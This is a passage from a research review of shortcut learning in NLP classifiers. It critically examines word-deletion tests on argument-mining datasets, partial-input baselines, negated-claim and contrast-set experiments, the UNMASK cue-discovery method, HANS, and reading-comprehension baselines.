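| TACO (Twitter debate) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 71% |
| USELEC (presidential debates) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 67% |
| WTP (Wikipedia talk pages) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 53% |
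| AEC (online debate) | 0.96 | 0.59 | 20% |

The median over all 17 datasets is 82%. On FINARG, the dataset of company earnings calls, the score rose by 0.01, which is well within the noise. The percentages are least reliable where the original score was low. For WTP, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 59% because of rounding alone.

AEC works as a check on the method. Its labels seem to record the presence of five phrases, most of which consist of function words. Deleting function words therefore removes nearly everything that determines the label, and the score collapsed as expected. This shows that the test can detect when a dataset depends on function words, and it found much less dependence in most of the other datasets.

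Function words seem to matter more in conversation and debate than in scientific writing. SCIARK and ARGUMINSCI, the other two collections of scientific texts, kept 91% and 85%. A claim in an abstract often states results, which can contain distinctive content words, whereas speakers in a debate may signal a position with "I", "should" or "but". AFS and CMV (a Reddit forum) are exceptions, because both are online debates but kept 91% and 88%.

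### Retraining or deleting only at test time

Researchers can run a deletion test by training a new model on the reduced text, or by taking a model trained on whole sentences and shortening only the sentences it classifies. The same score means something different in each test.

Retraining measures whether the remaining words are sufficient for the task. Suppose a classifier could score 0.75 with function words alone, 0.75 with content words alone, and 0.79 with both, where chance is 0.50. If researchers delete the function words and train a new classifier, it will keep 86% of the above-chance score (0.25/0.29). It will do so even if the classifier trained on whole sentences relied entirely on function words, because the new classifier learns to use the content words instead.

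Deleting words only at test time tests the original classifier directly, but BERT was pretrained and fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, not on text like "governments spend money improving roads highways". If the score falls, the classifier may have needed the missing words, or the odd text may have disrupted it in some other way. If the score stays the same, that is strong evidence that the classifier did not need the missing words. One control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen words and compare the two drops in score. LIME has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it also runs the classifier on sentences with missing words.

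Jakobsen and colleagues retrained their models. Feger and colleagues write that they assessed "transformer performance after systematically removing" the words, but do not say whether they trained new models. Feger writes in his dissertation that the experiments were repeated with only content words kept, which suggests but does not confirm that the models were retrained.

The AEC scores also suggest that the models were retrained on the reduced text. A classifier that scores 0.96 on AEC has presumably learned to detect the five phrases. If it were then tested on text with most of these phrases removed, it would label nearly all the sentences non-arguments, and its macro F1 would be close to 0.33. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.59 on the reduced text, as would be expected of new models trained on that text if a few weak cues remained. A classifier trained on whole sentences could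 also score in this range if it had learned other cues as well as the phrases, but it would have been unlikely to learn them when the phrases were so reliable.

If Feger and colleagues did retrain, their results show that content words are enough for most of the benchmark performance on most of the datasets, but not that BERT used those words when it had whole sentences. The deletion test would then not fully support the paper's conclusion that the three standard models "often rely on" differences in content to inflate their benchmark scores. WRAP's larger loss would still mean that it could get something from function words that the other models could not. It might also mean that pretraining on whole tweets is less useful on fragments.

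### Small drops from low scores

BERT's drop from 0.58 to 0.56 in the matrix is about a quarter of its margin above chance, which was only 0.08. WRAP kept 0.06 of its 0.11 margin, or 55%. Many of the individual cells had no margin to begin with. Models trained on AEC average 0.46 on other datasets, and removing words cannot make guessing much worse. Averaging such cells with the rest makes any deletion look less harmful than it is for models that perform above chance.

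The significance tests need similar care. Feger and colleagues compared each model's 289 scores before and after deletion and found that "only WRAP showed a relevant decrease", with t = −8.91. The t-statistic divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (SD / √n)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the differences and n is their number. WRAP lost 0.05 on average, and √289 is 17, so SD must be about 0.05 × 17/8.91, or 0.095. If BERT's differences varied as much as WRAP's, a loss of 0.02 would give a t of about −3.6, which would also be significant. So either BERT's differences varied much more, or "relevant" refers to the size of the effect as well as its significance. In both cases, the test does not establish that BERT lost nothing.

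To support the claim that deletion makes no difference, researchers would have to state the largest change they would count as no difference and show that the plausible range of changes falls within that limit. RoBERTa's average did not change, and if its differences varied like WRAP's, the plausible range would extend about 0.01 either side of zero. This estimate treats the 289 scores as independent, but the 17 scores in each row share a training dataset and the 17 in each column share a test dataset, so the real uncertainty is larger.

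When the models trained on 16 datasets at once, the deletion significantly lowered the scores of three of the four. WRAP fell by 0.04, and BERT and RoBERTa by 0.03. DistilBERT's drop of 0.01 was not significant. These tests rest on 17 differences instead of 289, so a small loss is harder to detect. Feger and colleagues take the results as a sign that training on varied data makes models rely less on shortcuts. The results are at least evidence that function words help the models once the training data cover many sources.

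### What is left in the text

Even with half the words deleted, the models trained on 16 datasets scored 0.61 to 0.62 on the dataset left out of their training. These scores are at least as high as the matrix averages for whole sentences, which include tests on the models' own data. The larger and more varied training set evidently made up for the missing words.

This suggests that content words carry more than the subject matter of a dataset. The 17 datasets share little vocabulary, so the names of diseases or political issues in 16 of them should be of limited help with the seventeenth. Some of the remaining words must carry information that is useful in many datasets. These probably include verbs of opinion and stance words such as "murder", which are not deleted. This matters most for UKP, where an argument has to support or oppose the topic. Models may have kept 97% of their above-chance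 score there partly by using evaluative words, which are not a shortcut in the way that topic nouns are.

Removing about half the words from every sentence still leaves arguments slightly longer than non-arguments on average, so sentence length also remains a weak cue.

The boundary between the two classes of words also depends on the software, and the two deletions are not exact complements. In the sentence about transport routes, the deletion removed the verb "make" as well as grammatical words such as "they" and "to". Ready-made lists of stop words often contain words like "make", and according to *Chapter 3 Stop words*, part of an online textbook on text analysis, longer lists are more likely to include a meaningful word by mistake. Jakobsen and colleagues class "make" as a content word, along with "is", "has" and some uses of "more", so their strictest deletion removed it too. Adverbs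 such as "easily" can remain in both experiments, because Jakobsen and colleagues removed only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

A deletion test for shortcuts would remove topic nouns and leave evaluations in place. It would need handmade lists of topic words for each dataset. To avoid that work, Jakobsen and colleagues removed all content words instead.

### When discourse markers are the shortcut

Feger and colleagues treat discourse markers as part of the signal that a model ought to use. In an earlier study, *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis*, Opitz and Frank (2019) found that models can depend on markers too much in a related task, deciding whether one statement supports or attacks another. In one of their examples, the first statement is that legalising marijuana can increase its use by teenagers, and the second is that legalisation allows the government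 to set age restrictions. The second attacks the first, because age restrictions could prevent the increase. A writer might make this relation explicit with "however". Without such a marker, a reader has to work it out from what the statements mean.

Opitz and Frank used 402 student essays, the corpus from which PE comes. Its annotators had marked arguments clause by clause, so that in "Therefore, people should not smoke", the marked unit is "people should not smoke" and "Therefore" lies outside it. This let them divide the available information by position. One version of each classifier had access only to the words inside the units, including function words. Another had access only to the surroundings, which include neighbouring words such as "however" and the unit's position in the paragraph. A third had both. These classifiers predate the spread of BERT in the field and used hand-made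 features together with word vectors. The table gives macro F1 for three versions of the task:

| Task | Units only | Surroundings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or attack, from one unit | 0.573 | 0.670 | 0.693 |
| Support or attack, from two linked units | 0.563 | 0.708 | 0.685 |
| Support, attack or no link, from two units | 0.434 | 0.593 | 0.561 |

In all three tasks, the classifiers did better with the surrounding text than with the statements themselves. In two of them, adding the statements to that text lowered the score. Only 92 of the 1,113 linked cases in the test data are attacks, so the macro F1 scores depend heavily on a small number of examples. The advantage of the surrounding text was still statistically significant in all three tasks.

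Each of these classifiers was trained on only one kind of information, so the scores show that the surroundings are enough for good performance, as retraining does in the deletion tests. Opitz and Frank also claim that classifiers with access to both kinds tend to make little use of the statements, and they report that such classifiers are easy to fool, for example when the two statements come from different documents. A statement that followed "however" in one essay may follow "moreover" in another, although its relation to the marijuana claim has not changed. A classifier that depends on the marker will then get the relation wrong. Classifiers that were forced to use only the statements were more robust, but they scored lower on the essays.

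For this task, markers are a surface cue that fails when the context changes, and the words inside the statements carry the evidence that should decide the answer. This makes both deletion tests harder to interpret. A model that loses performance without function words may have used them to find the connection between a claim and a reason, or it may have just treated "because" and "should" as signs of an argument. Similarly, the models with restricted vocabulary may have succeeded on VACC without recognising reasoning, by using cues that appear in more datasets than topic words do.

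### Reading the deletions together

Both studies used UKP, where models kept 97% of their above-chance score with only content words and 48% with only function words. The figures are not directly comparable, because Feger and colleagues used two labels and mixed the topics, while Jakobsen and colleagues used three labels and held one topic out. But the two percentages add up to far more than 100%, which suggests that much of the information about the labels is available from either kind of word. When cues overlap this much, removing one and retraining gives little evidence of which one the model used before.

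A model can therefore score well on most of these benchmarks without the words that connect a claim to its reason, so a good score is weak evidence that the model has found the connection. In Jakobsen and colleagues' results, content words also become less useful the further the test data is from the training data. Content words raised performance on nearly every held-out UKP topic, made little difference on the IBM sentences, and lowered performance on VACC. A shortcut would produce this pattern, although the change in definitions between UKP and VACC may account for part of it.

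The evidence that trained models use topic words is weaker. It comes mainly from LIME, and topic words make up about a third of the words LIME ranks highest, not the 62.5% that Jakobsen and colleagues report. Stance words make up another fifth, and the models also gave some weight to claim indicators. BERT's predictions across the UKP topics therefore seem to depend on a mixture of all three, but neither deletion test can measure the proportions.

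## Partial inputs and minimal edits

Deleting content words removes both topic cues and legitimate evidence. Some tasks allow a cleaner test, because each example has several parts and doing the task properly requires all of them. A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only some of the parts. If it still scores well, the labels must be predictable without the intended judgement.

### Answering without the question

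The method became popular in natural language inference, the task that the SNLI and MNLI datasets were built for. The first sentence of each pair is called the premise (here just a given sentence, not a reason in an argument), and the second is the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses, and it got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

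"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" traces the cues to the ways crowdworkers write quickly. A worker can write a hypothesis that follows from the premise by removing details, which makes it short, or a neutral one by adding a purpose or a cause, which makes it long. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample answer was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

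Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses. But on one dataset that a program had generated from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model given the whole input (80.6%). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that the problem remains when language models replace crowdworkers.

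A high partial-input score can come from knowledge of the world or from accidental regularities in the dataset, and the score alone does not distinguish between them. For example, one hypothesis in these datasets states that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a well-informed reader can guess without seeing the premise that it is probably labelled as true. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be part of understanding language, whereas accidental regularities are not.

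Gururangan and colleagues also used their hypothesis-only classifier to divide the test data into "easy" examples, which it got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion, but a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored 0% on the hard part, so the full-input model must have been doing something else too. The hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues.

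### Choosing the warrant

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) is the best-known study to use partial inputs on arguments. The task is to choose the warrant that links a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first makes the reason support the claim, while the second makes it support the opposite claim, because people who tried to avoid Google would end up there anyway.

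The best of 20 BERT runs got 77% of the test items right, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT could know enough about search engines and monopolies to do this, and looked for cues in the warrants. They describe a cue with three quantities:

- applicability α: the number of items in which the cue occurs in exactly one of the two warrants
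- productivity π: the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct
- coverage ξ = α/n, where n is the number of items in the dataset

For "not", productivity is 0.61 and coverage is 0.64. In 1,000 such items, "not" would therefore separate the warrants in 640, and choosing the warrant that contains it would be right in about 390 of them. Someone who followed this rule and guessed on the other items would have an expected accuracy of

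ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36/2 = 0.57

These figures cover the whole dataset. On the training items, productivity is 0.65 and the rule scores 60%. On the test items, productivity is 0.52, so the rule scores just under 52% even though it applies to 77% of them. "Not" is therefore a predictive cue in training, but it cannot explain much of BERT's test score.

Niven and Kao found other, weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and then measured what all the cues could achieve together by withholding parts of the argument:

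| Input to BERT | Median of 20 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

The warrants alone contain no argument to complete, yet BERT's best run on them reached 71% accuracy. Adding the reason to the warrants raised this by 4 points, and adding the claim instead raised it by 2. The 71% and the two gains add up to 77%, BERT's best accuracy on the full input, so Niven and Kao concluded that spurious cues account for its entire performance.

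The separate gains add up to the full-input score only in the best runs. By the medians, adding the reason lowers the score by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2, which would predict 40% for the full input, worse than guessing. The medians are probably low because training failed in some runs, as it did in 5 of the 20 with the full input. Using the best runs avoids this problem, but each best score is the highest of 20 test scores and so partly reflects luck. Even with reliable scores, the gains from two kinds of information would not necessarily add up.

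The gains may also be partly legitimate. A reader who knows only the claim about Google can still see that "All other search engines redirect to Google" counts against it, so a model that does better when it sees the claim may be making a sensible inference. World knowledge could help even a model that sees only the warrants, because other search engines do not redirect to Google. A model can choose the true statement without understanding the argument, but that is a different failure from looking for "not". Most importantly, as with retraining in the deletion tests, the warrants-only score does not show what the full model uses.

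### Negating the claim

A second experiment gives better evidence about the full model. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. In the Google example, the claim became "Google is a harmful monopoly". Each warrant is right in one version and wrong in the other, so a model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and scores exactly 50%. This holds whether the model relies on the word "not", a subtler cue or general knowledge about search engines.

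BERT, trained on the original items, had a median accuracy of 50.5% on the balanced test set and a best run of 53%. If it still got about 71% of the original items right, it must have got only about 30% of the negated copies right, so it usually chose the same warrant when the claim was reversed. Unlike the sum of partial scores, this result comes from a model that was given the whole argument.

Niven and Kao infer that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that BERT did not take the direction of the claim into account after training on 1,210 items, many of which it could answer without doing so. BERT might have handled other kinds of edits better than negation. When Niven and Kao included negated copies in the training data, it scored above chance. They attribute this to cues that combine words in the claim with words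 in the warrant, but they give no scores, so readers cannot judge how much BERT had learned.

These results concern a model from 2018. Other researchers still use the task. *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020), for example, uses it to test whether training on artificial arguments improves a language model's reasoning on other tasks. For newer models, only scores on the balanced version would be informative, because the cues could raise any score on the original items.

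### Why partial inputs can mislead

A dataset can contain cues even if models score low on partial inputs. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this by adding code words to SNLI. If the premise contains A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. If the premise contains C, the same three letters stand for different labels. No single code word predicts the label, so a model trained on only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing from them, but a model trained on both can get every label right from the code words alone.

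Feng and colleagues also found a natural cue of this sort. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. In one case, the word "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in photo captions smile at cameras. The cues that Niven and Kao suspected in their negated training data would be of this kind, and a warrants-only test would miss them.

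A high baseline score can also mislead. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the baseline to a person taking an exam with half of each question missing. That person would learn to use the remaining clues, but might still do the task properly if given the whole question.

To find out what models do when they see both premise and hypothesis, they took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly and edited the premise to change the correct label. In one example, the hypothesis describes a girl riding an ox in a desert. It contradicts the original premise, which places her in a green field, but follows from the edited one, which places her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer after the edit and get the new example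 wrong.

RoBERTa usually changed its answer. Its accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI examples was:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, and RoBERTa did about as well (75–76%) on 300 examples from a related task with two labels. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models can learn to use the premise even when the training data let them avoid it. Most of the table supports this, but RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples was 91%. The exception, 42%, is too low to be explained by sampling error, even with only 50 examples per cell. It occurs where neutral hypotheses became entailed. We would expect errors there if the extra details typical of neutral hypotheses still led the model to predict neutral.

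Later work suggests that the answer depends on the dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a random other example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Those fine-tuned on MNLI did so only 47–82% of the time, so they often gave the same answer for a hypothesis regardless of the premise.

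Partial-input scores did not reliably predict how often full models failed the test. Models mostly passed where those scores were low, but where the scores were high, they failed often on MNLI and rarely on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2.0. Elazar and colleagues could not test SNLI, because its premises are photo captions so alike that two random sentences often seem to describe the same scene. Their results therefore qualify those of Srikanth and Rudinger without contradicting them. The test is also easy to pass. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share many words would pass, since random pairs share few.

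### Contrast sets

The negated claims and the rewritten premises are both minimal edits, small changes to a text that alter either the cue or the correct label while leaving the other fixed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that dataset builders make such edits to part of their test sets. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits usually change the correct label but keep most of the wording, and with it most of the cues. Experts make them without consulting any model's predictions, so that the set does not target one model's weaknesses.

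Besides accuracy, they report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets the original and all of its edited versions right. Four of their ten datasets show the range (the first two scores for DROP are F1, the rest accuracy):

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports or opposes a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
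| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. The researchers tested one another on PERSPECTRUM and scored 91.5% on the originals and 90.3% on the edits. On IMDb, their score fell by less than half a percentage point, while BERT's fell by almost ten.

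PERSPECTRUM is the closest of the ten datasets to argument mining. One item pairs the claim that school uniforms should be worn with the statement that they emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. The statement opposes the claim, but supports it when "worn" is changed to "banned". This edit is almost the same as Niven and Kao's negation, but the outcome was very different. A model that ignored the claim could never get both versions right, and RoBERTa got both right for most of the 217 pairs. The comparison does not explain the difference, because RoBERTa had more pretraining than BERT, and judging support or opposition may be easier than choosing a warrant. It does show that a fine-tuned transformer can respond to a reversed claim.

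Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures, because a model that passes has handled only the edits that somebody thought of. The method is fairly quick, at one to three minutes per example for most of the datasets, but it needs people who know exactly what the task is supposed to measure.

Label-changing edits also don't show which cue a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier labels "We should scrap school uniforms because they cost too much" an argument. Someone edits the sentence to "School uniforms cost more than they did in 2010", and the classifier still labels it an argument. It has evidently missed what matters, but it could be relying on "uniforms", "cost" or something else that survived the edit. To test a particular cue, a researcher has to change the cue without changing the correct label, for example by replacing "school uniforms" with "plastic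 bags" in the original sentence. If the prediction changes, the topic words were responsible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this second kind of edit to models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, moving a cue within the record of that work while leaving the error where it was.

### UNMASK: from candidate cues to edits

Cue-changing edits require a list of cues to test, and people tend to list the ones they already suspect. Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (August 2026) is the most developed attempt to automate the whole process. They applied it mainly to BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI.

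First, the language model GPT-4o read batches of examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It had to write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words. A sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs yielded 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

A statistical filter then used the odds ratio to measure how strongly each pattern was tied to a label. If 60 of 100 pairs with a pattern are contradictions, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 300 of the 900 pairs without it are contradictions, the odds are 300 to 600, or 0.5, and the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.5, or 3. To pass, a pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 that was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it had to meet both conditions again on a separate part of the data.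 Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

To find out whether a trained model uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrote examples so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. The Python code checked that the pattern was gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new version without knowing the original label, and the edit counted only if the two agreed. The effect of the pattern is the change in the classifier's probability for the label tied to it:

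Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counts as used if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant. The results on MNLI were:

| Pattern | Tied to | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
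| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "All" or "always" in one sentence, "no" or "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
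| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. But the patterns overlap so much that they amount to about three shortcuts: word overlap, negation or absolute words, and length. Both models used all three and differed only on particular combinations of negation and absolute words.

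Ravuru and Srivastava emphasize the last row because they found that the pattern with the highest odds ratio was the one that neither model used. But they tested that pattern on only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points is about as large as for several patterns that passed. By their own calculation, a test this small would detect an effect of the size they observed only about a third of the time. It is safer to say that they could not establish whether the models use the pattern.

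### How far to trust the edits

The edits are larger than "minimal" suggests. The feature "more than two shared words" counts words like "the" and applies to 88.5% of the entailment pairs. To remove it, GPT-4o has to reword most of a sentence, and even a careful reader might be slightly less certain that the new version follows from the premise. Part of the 15-point drop could therefore be a reasonable response to a harder example.

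When a text contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, and each pattern got credit for the whole change. In one example about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each figure is therefore an upper limit on what that pattern contributes.

Some edits also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, including 50 from MNLI, and judged that 45 of the MNLI edits had kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". If one edit in ten makes the original label less appropriate, and the classifier rightly lowers that label's probability by 50 points in those cases, the average falls by 5 points even if the classifier uses no shortcut. That drop is above the 3-point threshold and close to the smallest effects in the table, though well below the largest.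 A useful control would have GPT-4o rewrite the same examples just as heavily but leave the pattern in place.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the method to find nothing in sentiment classification. In two collections of film reviews, the statistical filter picked out lists of words like "superb" and "terrible". Thirteen of these patterns were frequent enough to test on BERT. In a single training run, BERT used none of them, and removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. Their explanation is that such words express the sentiment itself, so their link with the label is not spurious.

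The result has a simpler explanation. GPT-4o had to remove "superb" and keep the review favourable, so the edited review still had to contain praise in other words. The result shows that BERT does not depend on these particular lists, but a classifier that only counted words of praise would probably have passed the test too, if its vocabulary were large enough.

On toxicity, tested with online comments from the CivilComments collection, all ten patterns passed for both models. Seven of the patterns concern religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or related social issues, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. These are serious effects, since a comment is not toxic just because it mentions Muslims or gay people. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count insults as a shortcut but not praise in reviews,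 although insults help make a comment toxic just as praise helps make a review favourable. The procedure can measure how much a model relies on a word, but people still have to judge whether the model should rely on it.

They also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a collection of good and bad chatbot answers for testing the models that score such answers. In the safety section, apologetic wording was strongly associated with the preferred answer, and in the focus section, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected. They did not test a model here, so these are only cues in the data.

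### Using the cues to repair the models

Each pattern is a piece of code, so it can also sort the training data into groups without human labelling. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the models and compared several methods, running each three times.

Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, where the word-overlap rule fails. The best method trains BERT alongside a weak model that uses only UNMASK's patterns, so that BERT learns little from examples that can be classified from the patterns alone. This raised BERT's HANS score to 65.0% and lowered its MNLI score by about one point. RoBERTa rose from 74.5% to 78.6% on HANS. Much of the improvement did not require UNMASK's patterns. With a slightly simpler version of the method, the ten most label-specific single words brought BERT to 60.5% in one run, compared with an average of 63.8% for UNMASK's patterns. Results with UNMASK's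 patterns varied by about 4 points between runs.

For toxicity, the measure was accuracy on the group classified least accurately, such as toxic comments that mention Christians. The best method kept BERT's internal layers fixed and retrained only the output layer on balanced groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% earlier researchers reached with groups labelled by hand. Replacing UNMASK's patterns with single words that had passed the same statistical filter gave 68.2%. But unfiltered single words did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%, with the method that had worked best on HANS in its simpler form.

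The edits added little to these repairs. One toxicity pattern, interjections, failed a stricter test in which GPT-4o removed only that pattern. Leaving interjections out of the repair raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A smaller Δp also doesn't guarantee a better model. Retraining only the output layer on MNLI reduced the measured effect of the patterns on BERT by 62%, but it lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points, with no gain in robustness to compensate.

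UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among what it misses, which is a serious gap for argument mining. A program can check whether a sentence contains "guns" or "uniforms", but no fixed list of words captures the broader rule that a sentence naming the subject of a controversy is probably an argument. To write edits for that rule, someone would need to have it in mind already.

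## How common the effect is in other language tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relies on word overlap when it compares two sentences, but not on particular lists of praise words when it sorts film reviews. Results for other language tasks vary just as much, partly because researchers have used different tests.

### Natural language inference

Most of the evidence concerns natural language inference, largely because of one test set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three rules that a model might use to label a pair of sentences "entailment". Each rule is a special case of the one above it:

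| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that... | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs for / against the rule | BERT on HANS, rule right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
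| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

In MNLI, the first rule gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it covers. About half of its 261 exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, without giving up the first. (Tu and colleagues later counted 727 exceptions, presumably with a looser criterion.)

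HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. For each rule, half the pairs follow it and half break it. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly do what the verb describes, so a model can't guess the answer from plausibility.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly perfect on the half where the rules gave the right answer and almost always wrong on the other half. If the unusual sentences had only made BERT guess, it would have scored around 50% on both halves, so the direction of its errors is good evidence that it used something like these rules. Its scores on the two halves average about 55%, so an overall HANS score near 50% can mean either random guessing or strict use of a rule.

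BERT sometimes departed from the rules. It was right half the time when a word such as "if" or "unless" cancelled the entailment. But it was always wrong when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers' average is probably too high, since McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. BERT's design does not explain the pattern either, because BERT got nearly everything right after training on MNLI plus 30,000 examples similar to the test sentences.

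RoBERTa does better than BERT on HANS, but size alone has not solved the problem. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the much larger OPT and OLMo2 models on up to 128 sentence pairs, and their average HANS scores ranged from 51% to 67%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0% on SNLI but only 66.7% on HANS. The theory of rare counterexamples predicts these low scores, because a sample of 128 pairs would contain almost no exceptions to the overlap rule. But the overall scores do not show how much of the failure came from following the rule and how much from guessing.

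### Reading comprehension

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage and should need both. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five collections after making one of the two parts useless. They either paired passages with random questions or replaced the passages with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, where the measure is F1:

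| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (encyclopedia articles) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Each question in the Children's Book Test is a sentence from a story with one word missing, and the model chooses among ten candidates. For prepositions, the model did slightly better without the rest of the story. Most people could also pick a preposition from the sentence alone, so this result shows that these questions require little reading, but it doesn't show that the model used an accidental cue.

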